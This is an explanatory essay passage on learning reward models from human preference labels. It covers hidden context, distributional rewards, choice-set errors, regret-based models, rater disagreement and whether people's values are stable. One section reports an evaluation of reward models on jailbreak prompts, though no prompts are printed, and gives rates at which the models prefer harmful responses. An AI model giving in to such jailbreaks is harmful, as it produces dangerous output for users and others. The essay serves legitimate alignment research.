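The result depends on C, even though nobody ranks it first. If the developer had compared only A and B, A would have won by 60% to 40%. The hurried raters could also make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B. B's average would then fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, leaving A first with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count is known to give voters this kind of incentive, so raters who want to influence a model may have reason to misreport their preferences.

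B may still be the best single answer, since it is nobody's last choice. Whether it is depends on how much the hurried raters mind an explanation and how much the learners need one, which these labels don't show. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover an option's average value from such data. They give two cases in which raters compare an option with an alternative worth 0. In one, half the raters value the option at 3 and half at −1, for an average of +1. In the other, half value it at 1 and half at −3, for an average of −1. The votes split evenly in both cases.

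Their main example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for their studies. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1, while for the other 20% it is worth +10. The average value is +1.2, but 80% of users say they don't want the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

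The learned ranking still generally matches the ranking by average value if the effects of hidden context vary independently and in the same way for every option. Random mistakes in labeling can meet this condition. The Pell Grant example doesn't, because the grant's value differs between users far more than the value of advice on writing an essay does.

### Learning a spread of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues' remedy is to give each option a distribution of possible rewards. In one version, the reward model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, and the chance of choosing A over B is

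Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters choose A 92% of the time. If A's standard deviation is 2, the figure falls to 69%. Training can therefore account for inconsistent votes on an answer by widening its distribution. A second version gives each answer a probability for each of ten evenly spaced rewards.

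They tested the method on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. Most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward models could at first infer the instructions from the prompt. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite instructions. They then tested the reward models on responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers.

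| Training labels and scoring method | Prefers the harmful response to a jailbreak | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only, single score | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only, single score | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, average of ten-value distribution | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Both, cautious score from the same distribution | 13.4% | 66.2% |

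The cautious score is the reward that an answer has only about a 1% chance of falling below, according to the model. Compared with a single score, it roughly halved the preference for harmful responses but lowered accuracy about helpfulness by two percentage points. Using the average of the distribution increased the preference for harmful responses, so the benefit came from caution.

In the table, a model trained only on the helpfulness labels also agreed with raters 4.4 percentage points more often than one trained on the mixture, which is a rough measure of how much recording the instructions helps. A developer who had not recorded the instructions could still have noticed that something was missing. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the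 two together.

A wide distribution shows that some unrecorded circumstance matters but doesn't identify it. The cautious score also penalizes any answer that divides people, including information about the Pell Grant as well as instructions for a crime. In the coding example, recording which raters were learners would be more useful. A model could then learn both rankings exactly, and a chatbot that could tell the two kinds of user apart could give each the answer they prefer. If everyone had to get the same answer, the developer would still have to decide which group to favour.

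A reward model that distinguishes more answers doesn't solve this problem. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from treating different answers as the same, and the other from votes that no set of single scores can fit, such as cyclic votes. As a model distinguishes more answers, the first part shrinks, but the model has more conflicting votes to fit. In the paper's experiments, total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A perfectly trained model could ignore any detail that didn't help, so the limits of training presumably contribute to that result.

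### What the person could have chosen

A preference label normally records both options, but many other signals record only the one the person took. A shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging, having never noticed a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging and paying more. Suppose the robot initially thinks the flashy packet is equally likely to be better or worse for the shopper by 2 units of reward. Under reward-rational choice with β at 1, the purchase raises the probability that the flashy packet is better from 50% to 88%. If the robot knew that the shopper had seen only one packet, the probability would stay at 50%.

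The peanut example comes from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021). The researchers also simulated mistakes of this kind in four grids with a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person chose the best route from one set, while the robot assumed they had chosen from another. The researchers measured how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the true set.

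| Routes the robot assumed | Who had the best route available | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Too few | Both | 0.04 |
| Too many | Both | −0.04 |
| Some missing, some extra | Both | −0.001 |
| Too many | Only the robot's assumed set | 0.23 |
| Some missing, some extra | Only the robot's assumed set | 2.06 |

The first two rows cancel exactly because swapping the person's set with the robot's turns one mistake into the other. In the last row, the person's choice can be the worst route in the robot's set. Suppose every route open to the person crosses a lot of lava, and they take the least bad one. If the robot believes they could have taken several shorter routes with less lava, it infers that they like lava and long journeys, when in fact they dislike both.

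The average of 2.06 comes from a few large losses among 24 trials. The median loss was zero in every row, and the largest was 24.7. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. This advice would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume an option that the shopper hadn't considered.

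### Outcomes so far or good decisions

Even when a learner knows both options, it may not know what the rater was judging. In one video clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In another, a car about to crash turns away and only scrapes the wall. The first clip has the better outcome so far, but most people would probably prefer the second.

The standard model of such comparisons adds up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by their *regret*, or how far the decisions in them fall short of the best available. When actions have predictable results,

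regret = value of the start − (reward during the clip + value of the end)

where the value of a position is the total reward that the best possible driving would earn from there. Suppose a crash costs 50 and a scrape costs 5. The first car starts in a safe position worth 0 and ends in one worth −50, so the regret is 0 − (0 − 50), or 50. The second starts in a position worth −5, loses 5 and ends in safety, so its regret is zero.

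Knox and colleagues taught people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They scored each model by its average logarithmic penalty, which developers also use to train reward models. Guessing scored 0.69, the model that adds up rewards scored 0.62, and the regret model scored 0.57. The regret model's improvement over guessing was about 70% larger than the other model's, though it still left most of the uncertainty about people's choices unresolved. Reward functions learned under the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often when training data was scarce, but both models reached that standard with plenty of data.

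The choice of model can also determine what a learner could infer from unlimited data. Suppose a player loses 1 point for every move in a game until reaching a goal. Adding 2 to the reward for every move leaves the difference between two clips of equal length unchanged, so labels based on total reward can't rule out the new reward function. But each move now earns a point, so the best strategy is never to reach the goal. Labels based on regret distinguish the two functions because they depend on which decisions are best.

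A winning lottery ticket is a good outcome of what is usually a bad decision, and a rater could reasonably judge either. A developer can try to settle the matter by influencing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested several ways of doing this in similar games:

- Showing people each clip's total reward or its regret moved their labels towards that measure, even though nobody told them to use it.
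- Teaching people to calculate one of the measures also worked when they then labelled clips from the same game.
- When people moved to a new game after the training, only the training on total reward still had a significant effect. Those trained on regret reported more trouble concentrating.
- Changing only the wording of the question worked for some measures in some settings.

Labels that agreed better with the assumed model didn't always produce a better reward function. Labels from people trained to use regret led to near-optimal behaviour more often than labels from an untrained group, but labels from people trained to use total reward gave comparatively poor results.

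### Disagreement among raters

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that much of the disagreement between raters reflects real differences in what people value, although developers often treat it as a sign of error. They cite research by Zhang and colleagues in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Fewer than 25% of these disagreements looked like pure error, so more than a fifth of all the examples involved some other kind of disagreement, such as different views about how much detail an answer needs.

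A majority vote hides this, because 3–2 and 5–0 both produce the same label. Xu and colleagues recommend publishing each annotator's answers, along with information about the annotators' backgrounds. HelpSteer2 has since published the individual answers.

Raters can also agree on a word while wanting different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed written instructions for an ideal AI system from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but some people wanted claims with sources, others expert opinion, and others unpopular views. Most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. People disagreed outright about how human-like a system should be and how strict its safety restrictions should be.

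Many participants distinguished between what a system should do by default and what it should do on request. For example, someone might not want a chatbot to swear except in dialogue for a story. If a dataset omitted the request, this person's labels would look inconsistent.

These figures probably overstate the differences between people. The answers averaged 40 words, and someone who didn't mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted. Two people who independently sorted a sample of the answers into categories also agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. None of these studies measures how much a reward model improves when the data includes who gave each label.

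### Whether there is a stable target

Correcting for context makes sense if people have stable values and context only affects how they express them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues take this view, and their method aims to change people's labels without changing their reward functions. People with stable values can still choose differently in different settings. For example, someone who wants short answers at work and long ones at home may have a single set of values that takes the setting into account.

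The psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. Some of the evidence comes from gambles. When people are offered either a good chance of a small win or a small chance of a large one, many choose the first but put a higher price on the second. Collecting more choices and prices would not remove this conflict, because it is systematic. A learner that treated both as measurements of the same reward function could reach different conclusions depending on how many of each the developer had collected.

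Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite similar evidence that annotators who believe their answers will train an AI system sometimes override their own judgement to teach it the norms they think it should follow. They also cite work that treats labels as survey answers, which depend partly on the survey's design, rather than as observations of stable preferences.

Another criticism is that preferences are the wrong target even if they are stable. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) summarise an argument by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues against three common assumptions: that preferences adequately represent values, that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI systems to preference data makes them safe. According to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, RLHF treats a deep moral commitment the same as a superficial taste.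 A label for the kinder answer counts as one win, as does a label for the more neatly formatted answer.

Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values and relied heavily on preferences as a substitute. They chose from papers that cited four influential works on training language models or other systems with human feedback. That search was likely to find many papers about preferences, so the result may not describe alignment research as a whole.

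Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards negotiated by everyone with a stake in them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, also reject preferences as the target, but worry that negotiation could endorse harmful values if enough participants held them. They want developers to train systems for competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the law, and to let people's preferences decide what those limits leave open. For instance, a developer would measure accuracy by checking forecasts against events instead of asking raters which answer they liked.

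Kazeev and Phan mainly argue that people say they want accurate and honest systems but reward answers that agree with their own views. However, they defend their proposed limits as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. That is still a claim about what people want, and it needs evidence. The participants in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's study would support truthfulness in general, but many would disagree about how a system should practise it.

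### Evidence that would separate the views

To test whether a question reveals a preference or helps create it, researchers could randomly assign people to one of two ways of asking about an unfamiliar trade-off, such as how far a medical chatbot should put comfort before frankness. If the groups answered differently, the researchers could then give everyone the same information, show them both versions of the question, and ask again several weeks later in a new format. If people had stable values all along, the groups should converge, and people should mostly agree about which version had misled them. If the first question had shaped their preferences, the groups should stay apart. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' experiments can't settle this, because the researchers taught participants which outcomes to value.

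Prediction is another test of whether values are stable. If they are, a single reward function and a model of how context affects answers should predict choices in contexts that the researchers didn't use to fit them. The researchers would have to fix both before seeing those choices, because a flexible enough account of context could explain any choices after the fact, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's planners could explain any behaviour. Values may be more stable on some topics than on others. People who have searched the web for years probably know whether they want to see sources, but fewer may have a settled view on how human-like a machine should be.

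Neither test would show whether preferences are the right target, since a harmful preference can be stable. To test Kazeev and Phan's claim that people reward answers they would not endorse on reflection, however, researchers could ask users to rate a chatbot's advice when they receive it and again once they know how it turned out. If users later favoured accurate advice they had disliked at first, a developer would have good reason to trust the later ratings more. But the developer could not use those ratings to decide what to do when a user's considered wishes would harm someone else.
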